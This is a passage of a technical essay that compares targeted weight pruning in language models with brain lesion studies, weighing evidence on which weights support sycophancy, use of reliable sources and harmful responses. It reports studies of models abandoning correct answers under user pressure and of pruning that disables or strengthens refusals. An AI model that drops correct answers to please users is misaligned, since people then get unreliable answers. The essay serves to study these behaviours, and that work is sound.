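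The index is particularly misleading when the sets differ greatly in size. For example, the older, unsigned method of disabling refusal removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the signed one. Orgad and colleagues report a "near-zero overlap" of 0.02% between the two selections in Llama, without specifying the measure. If it is the Jaccard index, it could not exceed about 0.04%, even if the larger set contained the whole smaller set. An index of 0.02% would then mean that about half of the smaller set is also in the larger one.

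## What lesion studies can and cannot show

Orgad and colleagues compare B-TAP to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer how the brain is organised from the abilities that are lost or spared after damage. Fellows (2012) explains in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology* that lesion studies can establish that a region is necessary for a behaviour, whereas most other methods, including standard brain imaging, provide only correlations. Vaidya, Pujara and colleagues (2019) argue in *Lesion Studies in Contemporary Neuroscience* that permanent lesions still provide vital data of a distinct kind, even as the number of other techniques grows. But showing that some tissue is necessary for memory doesn't show that the brain has a separate memory system. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what evidence would show that, and pruning raises the same problem.

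### Memory after hippocampal surgery

In the first half of the twentieth century, most researchers thought that memory was spread widely across the brain. According to *A little history goes a long way*, this view was partly due to Karl Lashley, whose work suggested that memory depended more on how much cortex was damaged than on where. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported on ten patients who had lost parts of the temporal lobes in surgery. The best known, H.M., had epilepsy that drugs could not control. In 1953, surgeons removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes to a depth of 8 cm, including much of the hippocampus.

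Nineteen months later, H.M. had an IQ of 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but his memory quotient, a score on a similar scale, was 67. Half an hour after lunch he couldn't remember having eaten. He and the other severely affected patients could still hold a three-figure number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted them. This is a single dissociation, because the damage impaired memory for new events but spared reasoning, perception and early memories.

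All eight of Scoville and Milner's patients who had lost hippocampal tissue on both sides had some memory impairment. Another patient, I.S., had lost only the uncus and the amygdala, which lie in front of the hippocampus, and had a memory quotient of 125. But she had lost less tissue than the others, so either the location or the amount could explain her result. Better evidence that location matters came from another team's patient, whose memory loss was only temporary after losing the outer cortex of both temporal lobes but keeping part of the hippocampal region on each side. Scoville and Milner could not tell whether the amygdala also contributed, because every operation that removed the hippocampus on both sides had removed the amygdala too. In a network, a researcher could test this by zeroing each part separately.

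### How a double dissociation rules out difficulty

H.M.'s results don't show that the brain has two memory systems. Remembering lunch half an hour later may just be harder than holding on to three digits. Suppose both tasks use the same memory, but the digits need 20% of its capacity and the lunch needs 60%. Damage that leaves 40% of the capacity would abolish memory for the lunch and spare memory for the digits.

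*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes a patient, K.F., with the opposite pattern. He had injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He could repeat single digits perfectly, but only 12 of 20 pairs and 6 of 20 strings of three.

Warrington and Shallice checked whether poor hearing or speech could explain this. They read out digits at the same speed and asked K.F. to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He caught all 20 and tapped wrongly once in 60 other digits, so he was hearing them properly. When he could point to the digits instead of saying them, he still got only 15 of 20 pairs right and none of the strings of three. His long-term learning was normal. He learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, while healthy people averaged nine, and he recalled seven of the words two months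 later.

K.F. and H.M. also took the same test of learning word pairs. K.F. scored 14.5, close to the average of 15.7 for healthy people in their twenties. H.M. got none of the hard pairs right and did not improve with practice. But H.M. could hold a three-figure number in memory, which K.F. usually could not. Warrington and Shallice concluded that K.F. and amnesic patients together showed a double dissociation within memory.

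Each patient did better than the other on one of the two tasks, and a difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain this. If both tasks depended on a single capacity, and more of it never made performance worse, the patient with more capacity left would do at least as well as the other on both.

A weaker pattern can look similar. Suppose patient A scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while patient B scores 20% and 40%. A's better task is task 1 and B's is task 2, but A outscores B on both. This can happen with a single capacity if performance on task 1 falls more steeply as that capacity shrinks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out, two pruned models must each outperform the other on one ability, as Orgad and colleagues report for producing and refusing harmful content.

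Even a strong double dissociation does not establish what the damage impaired. Many researchers concluded that patients like K.F. had lost a store for the sounds of words. *The phonological store of working memory* disputes this, on the grounds that these patients perform much like healthy people who repeat irrelevant speech while remembering a list. The damage may therefore have impaired the processes that people use to hear and rehearse words, rather than a separate store.

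Other critics have objected that such patients are too rare to support general conclusions, or that researchers overlooked their language problems. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* reports nine patients who were impaired on three tests of verbal short-term memory but had no measurable impairment in naming pictures, perceiving sounds, or understanding and repeating words. This is a good answer to both objections, but it doesn't show whether the patients have lost a memory store or the ability to rehearse.

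### When two abilities fall together

Damage that impairs two abilities is weaker evidence about how they are organised, because one injury can damage two separate mechanisms. While removing hippocampal tissue from a patient called A.Z., the surgeon accidentally injured a nearby region. Afterwards she had a poor memory and was blind in the left half of her visual field. We know that the operation damaged two regions, so we don't infer from her case that memory and vision share a mechanism. After a stroke or an accident, it can be much harder to tell whether one mechanism was damaged or two.

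Pruning 1,000 weights also damages many parts of a model at once. If sycophancy and the use of reliable sources both decline, some of the pruned weights may support only one behaviour and some only the other. A researcher could test this by scoring each pruned weight on both behaviours, then separately zeroing the weights that score high only on sycophancy and those that score high only on source use. If each smaller cut impaired only one behaviour, the two behaviours would depend at least partly on different weights.

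When two behaviours are impaired together, this is better evidence that they depend on the same components after targeted pruning than after a brain injury. An injury damages whatever lies nearby, so it can impair two unrelated functions because they are close together. A score computed on sycophantic answers should not favour weights that support only the use of reliable sources, and very few of those would be selected by chance. The selected weights are therefore more likely to support both sycophancy and the use of reliable sources, although they may do so in unrelated ways.

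### Double dissociations without separate modules

Researchers have traditionally inferred from a double dissociation that each patient has lost a different module, a component dedicated to one function. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, tested this inference on a connectionist network, a small neural network that models human thinking. The network read words aloud by way of their meanings.

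The network Bullinaria describes had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with small hidden layers in between. Additional "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units to turn an approximate meaning into the correct one. The network was trained on 40 words, and the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. The same double dissociation occurs in people. One patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

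Concrete words benefited more from the clean-up units because they had more features, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections, but neither part of the network was dedicated to one kind of word. Bullinaria accepts this explanation and argues that the only disagreement is about whether to call the two sites "modules". This seems right. The dissociation showed that the two sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, but a researcher who inferred an abstract-word module would have been wrong. Similarly, comparing two pruned models can show that two sets of weights contribute differently to two behaviours without showing that either set is dedicated to one of them.

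Plaut also found that random lesions of the same size could have different effects, and that damage to either site could produce either deficit. This is a problem for single-patient studies, because researchers tend to publish the most striking cases. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism and explained them as the two tails of a bell curve. If random lesions impair two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the two scores follows such a curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then about 23 of 1,000 lesions would favour the first task by more than 20 points, and about 23 would favour the second by as much. Reporting one lesion from each group would appear to show a strong double dissociation, although the differences arose by chance.

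Bullinaria replies that many such results arise only because the networks are too small. In a small network, one unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. When he trained a network with 30 hidden units, many single connections contributed more to an output unit than all its connections combined, because the others partly cancelled them out. With 100 hidden units, very few did. In earlier work with Nick Chater, he had found that apparent double dissociations disappeared as networks grew. Only a single dissociation remained, in which damage impaired performance on exceptions more than on items that follow a rule.

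Language models are far larger than these networks, but that only partly removes the concern. Bullinaria's argument is about random damage, whereas B-TAP is designed to find weights with unusually large effects and may find a few that matter a great deal even in a huge model. Size also does not remove every counterexample. Bullinaria obtained a strong double dissociation between common exceptions and rare rule-following items in a network without modules.

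Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits. He still accepts that even a single dissociation can count against a specific theory. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not made-up ones, which certain network models of reading have trouble explaining.

### Deleting transistors from a microprocessor

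In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of them. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding numbers, and one looks specific to a game if only one of the three games depends on it. Jonas and Kording expect that this apparent specificity would not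 generalise to other games.

The experiment correctly showed that Donkey Kong fails without these transistors, but it would be a mistake to name a component after the behaviour that fails without it. Similarly, a set of weights that a model needs for sycophancy may perform a more general operation that the benchmarks don't require. Testing more behaviours makes this mistake less likely, and B-TAP studies test far more than three. They can still miss effects, as the refusals of harmless financial questions showed.

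Jonas and Kording suggest that deleting transistors would be more informative if researchers could isolate one function, for example by making the processor repeat the same mathematical operation. Isolating a function is easier in a language model than in a brain, where it is hard, because a researcher can give the model pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, such as whether the user endorses an answer.

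They also argue that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding how a system works. Likewise, using pruning to find the weights that sycophancy depends on doesn't explain what those weights compute.

### Distant effects and recovery

Damage to one part of the brain can disrupt other parts. One of Scoville and Milner's patients, E.G., lost the hippocampus on the right side only. For several weeks her memory was impaired much like that of patients who had lost tissue on both sides, but 16 months later it was normal. Scoville and Milner attributed the temporary impairment to pressure on the other side of the brain. If they had tested her only in the first few weeks, they might have attributed the impairment to the loss of the tissue they had removed.

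Damage to a region can also cut nerve fibres that only pass through it. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* lists this among the things researchers need to control for. Injuries to different regions can cause the same problem. Cohen, Soussand and colleagues (2019) note in *Looking beyond the face area* that people can become unable to recognise faces after damage to a region specialised for faces or after damage elsewhere. They therefore used the locations of many patients' injuries to look for a network of connected regions.

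Recovery can turn a shared impairment into a dissociation. At 24, a patient known as J.B. lost most of her language after surgery on the left side of her brain. According to *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, she recovered well except for a severe and lasting impairment of verbal short-term memory. Early tests would have suggested that language and short-term memory had failed together, while later tests suggested they were separate. The later result could mean that the damage to language was temporary, or that other regions took over.

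Pruned models avoid some of these problems. They don't recover gradually unless someone retrains them, although later layers can sometimes compensate immediately. But pruning still has distant effects, because zeroing a weight changes the activations that reach later layers. The weight may also matter only because it passes on information that other weights use, much like a nerve fibre passing through a damaged region.

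### How brain lesions and pruning differ

| | Brain lesion | Targeted pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Depends on accident, disease or treatment | The researcher chooses the weights |
| Extent | Often uncertain | Known exactly |
| Comparison | Other people, or earlier tests of the same patient | An intact copy given the same prompts |
| Repetition | No two injuries are identical | Anyone with the model can repeat the cut exactly |
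| Control | Patients with other injuries | Matched random pruning, as often as needed |
| Later changes | The brain may reorganise | The remaining weights stay fixed |

Researchers who prune a language model know exactly what they removed and can test the model in detail beforehand. These are considerable advantages. Scoville and Milner couldn't be sure exactly what tissue their patients had lost, and most of the patients had been too ill for detailed testing before surgery.

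However, choosing the weights also makes a dissociation easier to produce. B-TAP selects weights for their effect on a behaviour, whereas a motorcycle accident damages brain tissue regardless of its effect on short-term memory. A researcher who prunes for behaviour A while protecting B, then prunes for B while protecting A, may produce a double dissociation even if the model has no separate mechanisms for the two.

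Suppose a model has a million weights, each of which supports both behaviour A and behaviour B. A weight's support for each behaviour is an independent random number between 0 and 1, so the model has no separate parts for A and B. Zeroing 1,000 random weights would remove about 500 units of support from each behaviour. But roughly 1,000 weights will, by chance, support A by more than 0.968 and B by less than 0.032. Zeroing those would remove about 1,000 units from A and only 16 from B. Zeroing the weights with similarly high support for B and low support for A would have the reverse effect.

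The selection procedure in effect picks cases from the two tails of the bell curve, but a large effect is harder to produce this way. In the imaginary model, any cut that removes two thirds of the support for A must also remove at least a third of the support for B. Pruning curves on which harmfulness falls by more than 90% while accuracy drops only slightly are therefore evidence against such an even mixture, though they don't rule it out, because a behaviour might collapse after losing only a small part of its support.

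Researchers can also identify the same region in different brains. After Scoville and Milner's work, researchers tried to reproduce H.M.'s memory loss in monkeys and found that cutting a major connection of the hippocampus severely impaired the animals' memory. There is no known equivalent for a set of 1,000 weights scattered through a language model. The weight in row 5, column 12 of a matrix in Llama has no counterpart in Qwen. Even within one model, a weight's position has no meaning of its own, because a researcher can reorder the hidden units of an MLP, along with their connections, without changing any output.

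Researchers can repeat the B-TAP procedure on another model to see whether it has a similar effect. They can check whether the same weights are responsible only between copies of one model, including fine-tuned versions, because each weight in one copy has an obvious counterpart in the other.

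## Evidence from sycophancy and the use of context

Training may teach a model to drop a correct answer when the user disagrees, because people tend to rate agreeable answers more highly and developers train models on such ratings. Shapira and colleagues instead attribute this sycophancy to in-context updating, the general process models need for revising their answers when a prompt contains new information. A user's opinion is new information too, though often weak evidence, and they argue that sycophancy occurs when the model relies on it too heavily. If they are right, the weights that support sycophancy should also help the model accept a correction from a textbook, and zeroing those weights should reduce both.

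### Claims from users and from other sources

Before pruning anything, Shapira and colleagues tested four commercial models, two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5. They took exam questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The models often switched to that option, whoever endorsed it. They deferred most often to professors, textbooks and lookup tools, far less often to the user, and least often to a friend or stranger the user quoted. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

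Other studies disagree about how much authority matters. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models gave in to users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen attributed wrong hints on medical questions to people with different levels of expertise and found that models followed the hints in proportion to the apparent authority. The results may differ because a user's claim of expertise influences models less than a hint attributed to a named outside expert.

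Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This suggests that the models weren't adapting their answers to please a reader. The result is weaker evidence about where the behaviour comes from, because training on human ratings could have produced a habit of agreement regardless of who reads the answer.

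Models that resisted users also tended to resist credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. In half of these cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source endorsed the correct one. Opus may just hold its first answers more firmly, so a comparison between models can't show that the two behaviours share a mechanism, whereas pruning makes the comparison within one model.

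### Pruning compared with prompts and steering

The pruning experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each pruning set contained equal numbers of wrong suggestions and doubts about the correct answer. Half of these appeared in the same message as the question and half came after the model's answer. The selection used neither claims from outside sources nor correct suggestions.

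Shapira and colleagues compared pruning with activation steering and with two system prompts. The "reflective" prompt asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing. The "assertive" prompt tells it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer just because the user pushes back. The table gives flip rates, in percent, on questions not used in the selection.

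| | Original | Pruned | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same wording as pruning set | 57.4 | 37.5 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 55.0 |
| Llama, user wants a certain answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 4.3 | 19.0 | 40.5 |
| Llama, pushback after the answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama, user gives a reason | 89.7 | 55.4 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 85.3 |
| Qwen, same wording as pruning set | 51.3 | 29.4 | 48.3 | 43.6 | 50.3 |
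| Qwen, user wants a certain answer | 73.6 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 35.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen, pushback after the answer | 38.1 | 14.8 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen, user gives a reason | 72.1 | 45.5 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 66.4 |

Pruning lowered every rate by a third to three fifths, while random pruning left them almost unchanged. In Llama, the reflective prompt worked much better than pruning in three of the four conditions, but it did little when the user gave a reason. These reasons had almost no content, such as the claim that the question's wording rules out the other choices. A model that follows the prompt and considers the user's claim may still accept such a reason as an argument.

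The reflective prompt also lowered Llama's accuracy on other tasks more than pruning did. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 37.2% with the prompt and to 21.6% with steering, but only to 61.6% after pruning. On MMLU, it fell from 57.0% to 35.9% with the prompt and to 45.0% with steering, but was 57.7% after pruning. The prompt may have lowered scores partly because the model discussed questions when the tests expected short answers. Pruning lowered Llama's accuracy most on plain OpenBookQA questions, from 77.6% to 74.4%.

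Prompts and steering also made models less willing to follow credible sources, although the prompts mention only the user. The fall in adoption of the user's position correlated with the fall in adoption of the source's position, at 0.90 across the open models and 0.87 across the commercial models, where only prompts were possible. Pruning, prompts and steering all reduce both behaviours, but pruning is the only one of the three that can link them to particular weights.

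### Corrections from reliable sources

With the same 1,000 weights set to zero, Shapira and colleagues tested claims from experts, reference works, tools and sources with a stated record of accuracy. They measured how far each claim moved the model's log-odds in the direction it encouraged, towards an asserted option or away from a doubted one. Each cell shows the movement before and after pruning, with the claim and the question in a single message.

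| Claim | Llama, from user | Llama, from reliable source | Qwen, from user | Qwen, from reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the correct answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Doubts an incorrect answer | 1.59 → 1.32 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 11.71 → 7.63 | 17.20 → 11.29 |
| Asserts an incorrect answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
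| Doubts the correct answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 4.24 → 3.68 | 14.05 → 8.53 | 22.61 → 13.43 |

Suppose Llama gives the correct option a probability of 5% and the user then asserts that option. The original model's shift of 5.91 in log-odds would raise the probability to 95% after this correction, while the pruned model's shift of 2.95 would raise it to only 50%.

The figures for reliable sources fell by similar proportions, but they should have stayed about the same if the pruned weights supported only deference to users. Flip rates also fell in nearly every condition, for both helpful and harmful changes of answer.

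Pruning did not make the models better at distinguishing correct assertions from incorrect ones. In Llama, it reduced the influence of correct assertions by about half and that of incorrect assertions by 35% to 40%, so by this measure it removed more useful updating than harmful updating. In Qwen, it reduced the influence of incorrect assertions more. The comparison is loose because the correct assertions were about questions the model had got wrong, and the incorrect ones were about questions it had got right.

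### Selecting weights from source claims

To see whether the selection picks the same weights for both behaviours, Shapira and colleagues ran it again with 512 examples of claims from reliable sources and no user opinions. They kept the preservation set and all settings the same, and counted how many of the 1,000 weights also appeared in the sycophancy selection.

| Overlap with the sycophancy selection | Llama | Qwen |
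|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy again, with new examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Reliable sources, true and false claims | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Reliable sources, false claims only | 37.5% | 28.2% |
| Factual recall | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The selections for sycophancy and for reliable sources overlap a little under half as much as repeated selections for sycophancy overlap with each other. The true ratio is probably lower, because the preservation examples changed only between the repeated sycophancy selections, which would have reduced their overlap.

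The factual recall control shows that the overlap doesn't come from answering factual questions in general. But its questions had no answer options or added claims, so it differs from both other selections in format as well as content. A stricter control would use multiple-choice questions with a sentence that names an option for some other reason, such as an instruction to reply with C.

The overlap also doesn't show that the shared weights caused the joint decline. Zeroing only the 388 shared weights in Llama, and then only the other 612, would test this.

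### What the shared weights might do

All the source claims in the transfer test either assert or reject an answer option, as the user's claims do. The pruned weights might therefore copy whichever option the prompt asserts into the output, without helping to assess the evidence for it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a mechanism of this kind, in which certain attention heads copy whichever option they attend to, and a persuasive message works largely by redirecting their attention to a different option.

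In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a more elaborate version in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two pruned models. They patched individual heads on questions where a stated opinion had changed the model's answer. Heads in the later layers retrieve the answer whether or not the prompt contains an opinion, while a few earlier heads, which they call opinion heads, matter only when it does. Replacing the output of the four most influential opinion heads with their output on the prompt without the opinion reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

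These heads do more than copy a letter or a word. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads pass on a reference to the user's preferred answer, which the later heads look up. If the weights B-TAP selected belong to this route, "carrying an asserted option" may be a more exact description of in-context updating in these tests rather than an alternative to it.

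A user who says "I'd be pleased if you said C" offers no evidence for C, yet pruning reduced flips under such pressure by a third in Llama and by half in Qwen. A mechanism for weighing evidence should play little part in the response to a wish. The pruned Qwen model still moved much further in response to a reliable source than to a user (15.91 against 9.42 when the assertion was wrong). It could evidently still distinguish the two, so the pruned weights seem to affect how strongly a claim changes the answer more than how the model judges the source.

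The results for doubt are evidence against the idea that the pruned weights only carry named options into the output. A source that says C is not the correct answer still names C, so such weights would push the model towards C, and removing them should make the doubt more effective. Instead, doubt became less effective in every comparison. In Qwen its effect fell by 34% to 41%, about as much as the effect of assertions did. In Llama it fell by only 11% to 17%, compared with 35% to 53% for assertions, so carrying named options could explain most of the effect of pruning in Llama but not in Qwen.

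Chen and colleagues' work may explain the small decline in Llama. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before, and several of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. Doubt and assertion may depend on largely separate components in Llama. Half of the pruning set consisted of doubt, so the 1,000 weights could include some from each group of components.

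Broader kinds of copying and reading survived pruning. The pruned Llama could still pick up arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, as described earlier. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy went from 85.0% to 84.4% in Llama and from 82.2% to 82.6% in Qwen. The pruned weights therefore don't support the use of context in general. Shapira and colleagues showed that the pruned models respond less to statements about which answer is right, but none of those statements supplies a fact from which the model could work out the answer. It is an open question whether the models would also respond less to a passage that contradicts their answer without naming an option. BoolQ doesn't settle this, because its passages need not contradict what the model would have said anyway.

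Chen and colleagues also examined Llama before instruction training. Seven of its ten most influential early heads were the same as in the instruction-trained version, even though the prompt contained only a bare assertion and no user. Instruction training more than doubled the effect of the strongest heads. This suggests that a general mechanism already existed in the pretrained model, but it does not rule out the older explanation, since instruction training may cause the model to give stated opinions too much weight.

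### Evidence from attribution and training

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested models on messages that contain actual evidence. After a model answered, they either questioned a correct answer and proposed a wrong one, or responded to a wrong answer with a reference note supporting the right one. They used attribution patching to find the 50 most influential MLP neurons in each case. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model.

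This overlap agrees with the pruning result, but it may be inflated. Ma and colleagues compared both kinds of message with a prompt that had no second message, so neurons that respond to any follow-up could appear on both lists. They also scored neurons by their effect on the margin between the right and wrong answers. Neurons that help produce the final answer would affect that margin in both cases, even if pressure and evidence influenced them through separate pathways.

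Their training experiments give better evidence on whether the two behaviours can be changed separately. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep correct answers under pressure. On EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers it gave up fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a note also fell, by 53.7 points. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the share given up fell by 41.9 points and the share corrected rose by 9.6. Training on both goals together improved both behaviours in three of four datasets for Llama, but in only one for Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave way to begin with.

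Training against sycophancy can also make models reject valid corrections, as Shapira and colleagues warn. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. But the PopQA result shows that this isn't inevitable. Unlike zeroing the shared weights, training can change how the model uses them.

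The size of the trade-off may also depend on the test. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a model's balance between giving way and correcting itself varies with how much it is allowed to write before it answers. Shapira and colleagues asked for a single option letter, so their pruned models had no chance to reason about a claim before answering.

### Flattery and social sycophancy

People also call a model sycophantic when it praises poor work or endorses a user's questionable conduct. Pruning for factual sycophancy did not consistently reduce either. The share of overly positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. On ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, the average for open-ended questions fell only from 93.7% to 92.7% in Llama and from 96.3% to 94.7% in Qwen. Llama reversed its moral verdicts under pressure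 in 28% of cases, down from 33%.

These tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Random pruning raised Llama's positive feedback on arguments from 54.5% to 63.6%, which would match a change in just two of 22 responses. The ELEPHANT scores start so close to 100% that a model could become somewhat less inclined to validate users and still score above 90%. The results therefore give no reason to think flattery depends on the same weights, but they don't rule out some overlap.

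Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, provide better evidence that flattery is separate. They found different directions in the activations for sycophantic praise, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each by steering without affecting the others. The separation of praise fits the pruning result, but the separation of the two kinds of agreement is harder to reconcile with it, because pruning weakened the response to both correct and incorrect claims. The same weights may make a claim influence the answer whether or not it is true, while the activations also encode whether the claim matches what the model would otherwise answer. That would explain why steering can change one kind of agreement alone while zeroing the shared weights weakens both.

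## Necessity and sufficiency

Zeroing 1,000 weights in Llama lowered its flip rate by about a third. Together, those weights are therefore necessary for part of this model's sycophancy, namely the flips that disappeared. The claim holds only for the prompts tested and for that pruning budget.

Orgad and colleagues say that their results on harmful responses establish necessity but not sufficiency, and that they have not recovered the full mechanism behind the behaviour.

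### Four conclusions that don't follow

A set of weights can be necessary for a behaviour even if some weights in the set are not. Suppose weight a supports the behaviour and weight b does nothing. Zeroing both removes the behaviour, so the pair is necessary, but zeroing a alone would also remove it. If the two weights are redundant, so that either can support the behaviour without the other, the pair can be necessary even though neither weight is.

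In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. They used the same task as Faumi, in which the model completes a sentence with one of two names, and removed edges (connections between components) from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one of three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names. This is odd because the three edges form a single path from input to output, so one would expect the first cut to block the path and the second to add little.

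Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, compared removing whole sets of edges with removing single edges on a larger scale. The method removes edges in rounds, and after each round it trains a small addition to the model so that the model can still do the task with the remaining edges. Removing the entire final set reduced median accuracy on the naming task from 99% to 52%, close to chance, while removing equally many random edges left it at 98%. Yet few edges mattered individually. Across four tasks, the median share of edges whose individual removal lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points was only 2.5% to 15%. Nineteen of the final sets were small enough to test every combination of edges. Eleven of these contained no unnecessary edges, but in the worst case the method had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

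There are too many subsets of 1,000 weights to test them all, but zeroing random halves of the set would give some idea of how many weights contribute.

Finding that one set of weights is necessary for a behavior doesn't show that it is the only such set. If a signal passes through weight u and then weight v, zeroing either one blocks it, so both are necessary. In the experiments on harmful responses, pruning the next-ranked weights also had some effect.

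Pruning a set of weights can eliminate a behaviour even if the set doesn't compute it, just as unplugging a radio silences it although the power supply doesn't choose the programme. For example, suppose a signal $s$ in a model equals 2 if the user has endorsed option C and 0 otherwise, and the push towards C is $gs$, where $g$ is a weight equal to 1. Zeroing $g$ eliminates the user's influence, although $g$ is the same whatever the user says and other weights detect the endorsement. Testing the pruned model on general benchmarks would expose this problem if the whole model relied on the pruned weights, but not if only a few behaviours did.

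The weights that pruning spares may still be necessary for the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour needs two weights, one of which also supports factual recall. Pruning that protects factual recall will remove only the other, even though both are necessary. Orgad and colleagues say that the full mechanism for harmful responses must include general language components that many other tasks depend on. Fine-tuning their pruned models on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses, so the spared weights also retain much of what the behaviour needs.

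### Different cuts with the same effect

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared the cuts that different scores selected. They zeroed whole rows of matrices, where a row contains all the weights that feed one output, to make models refuse harmful requests more often. They looked for rows that favoured compliance more strongly on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones, and penalised rows that mattered for ordinary text.

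In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attribution-based cuts raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%. Before the cuts, the model refused 48.8% of the hate requests. After the cuts, it refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. In the comparison for hate, a control that zeroed equally many random rows in each layer produced an average refusal rate of 27.4%, against 81.4% for rows chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Which rows were cut therefore mattered, as well as their depth in the model.

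But a different set of rows could have the same effect. LRP and integrated gradients both raised refusal, although their top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of only 3% to 6%. This means the two sets shared 6 to 11 of every 100 rows, compared with one expected by chance.

Eswar and colleagues call such rows "sufficient" because zeroing them is enough to produce refusal. In the terms used here, this is a result about necessity, because compliance falls when the rows are removed. They conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", but for compliance the result looks more like the example of u and v. If either set of rows could support compliance alone, removing the other would leave compliance intact. Removing either set reduced it, which suggests that compliance depends on both.

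The edits also raised refusals on a harder test of harmless requests from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and the cuts for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points. These cuts typically removed 1% to 2% of all rows, at least a thousand times the share of weights that B-TAP removes. Two methods might agree more closely on a much smaller cut.

In a separate experiment, Eswar and colleagues tested whether consistent rankings are also reliable. They ranked the rows of the base Llama-3.1-8B model using 8 text samples and again using 128. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows, which should do relatively little harm if the ranking is right.

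| Score | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, adapted to rows | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most consistent scores gave by far the worst results. A ranking can be reproducible because it reflects a fixed property of the rows, such as their typical activation, that has little to do with their effect on the output. So the evidence that the weights selected for sycophancy matter is the fall in sycophancy after pruning, not the overlap between repeated selections.

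### Keeping only the chosen weights

The direct test of sufficiency is to keep the chosen weights, zero the rest, and see whether the behaviour appears. Orgad and colleagues report that the model collapses under this test.

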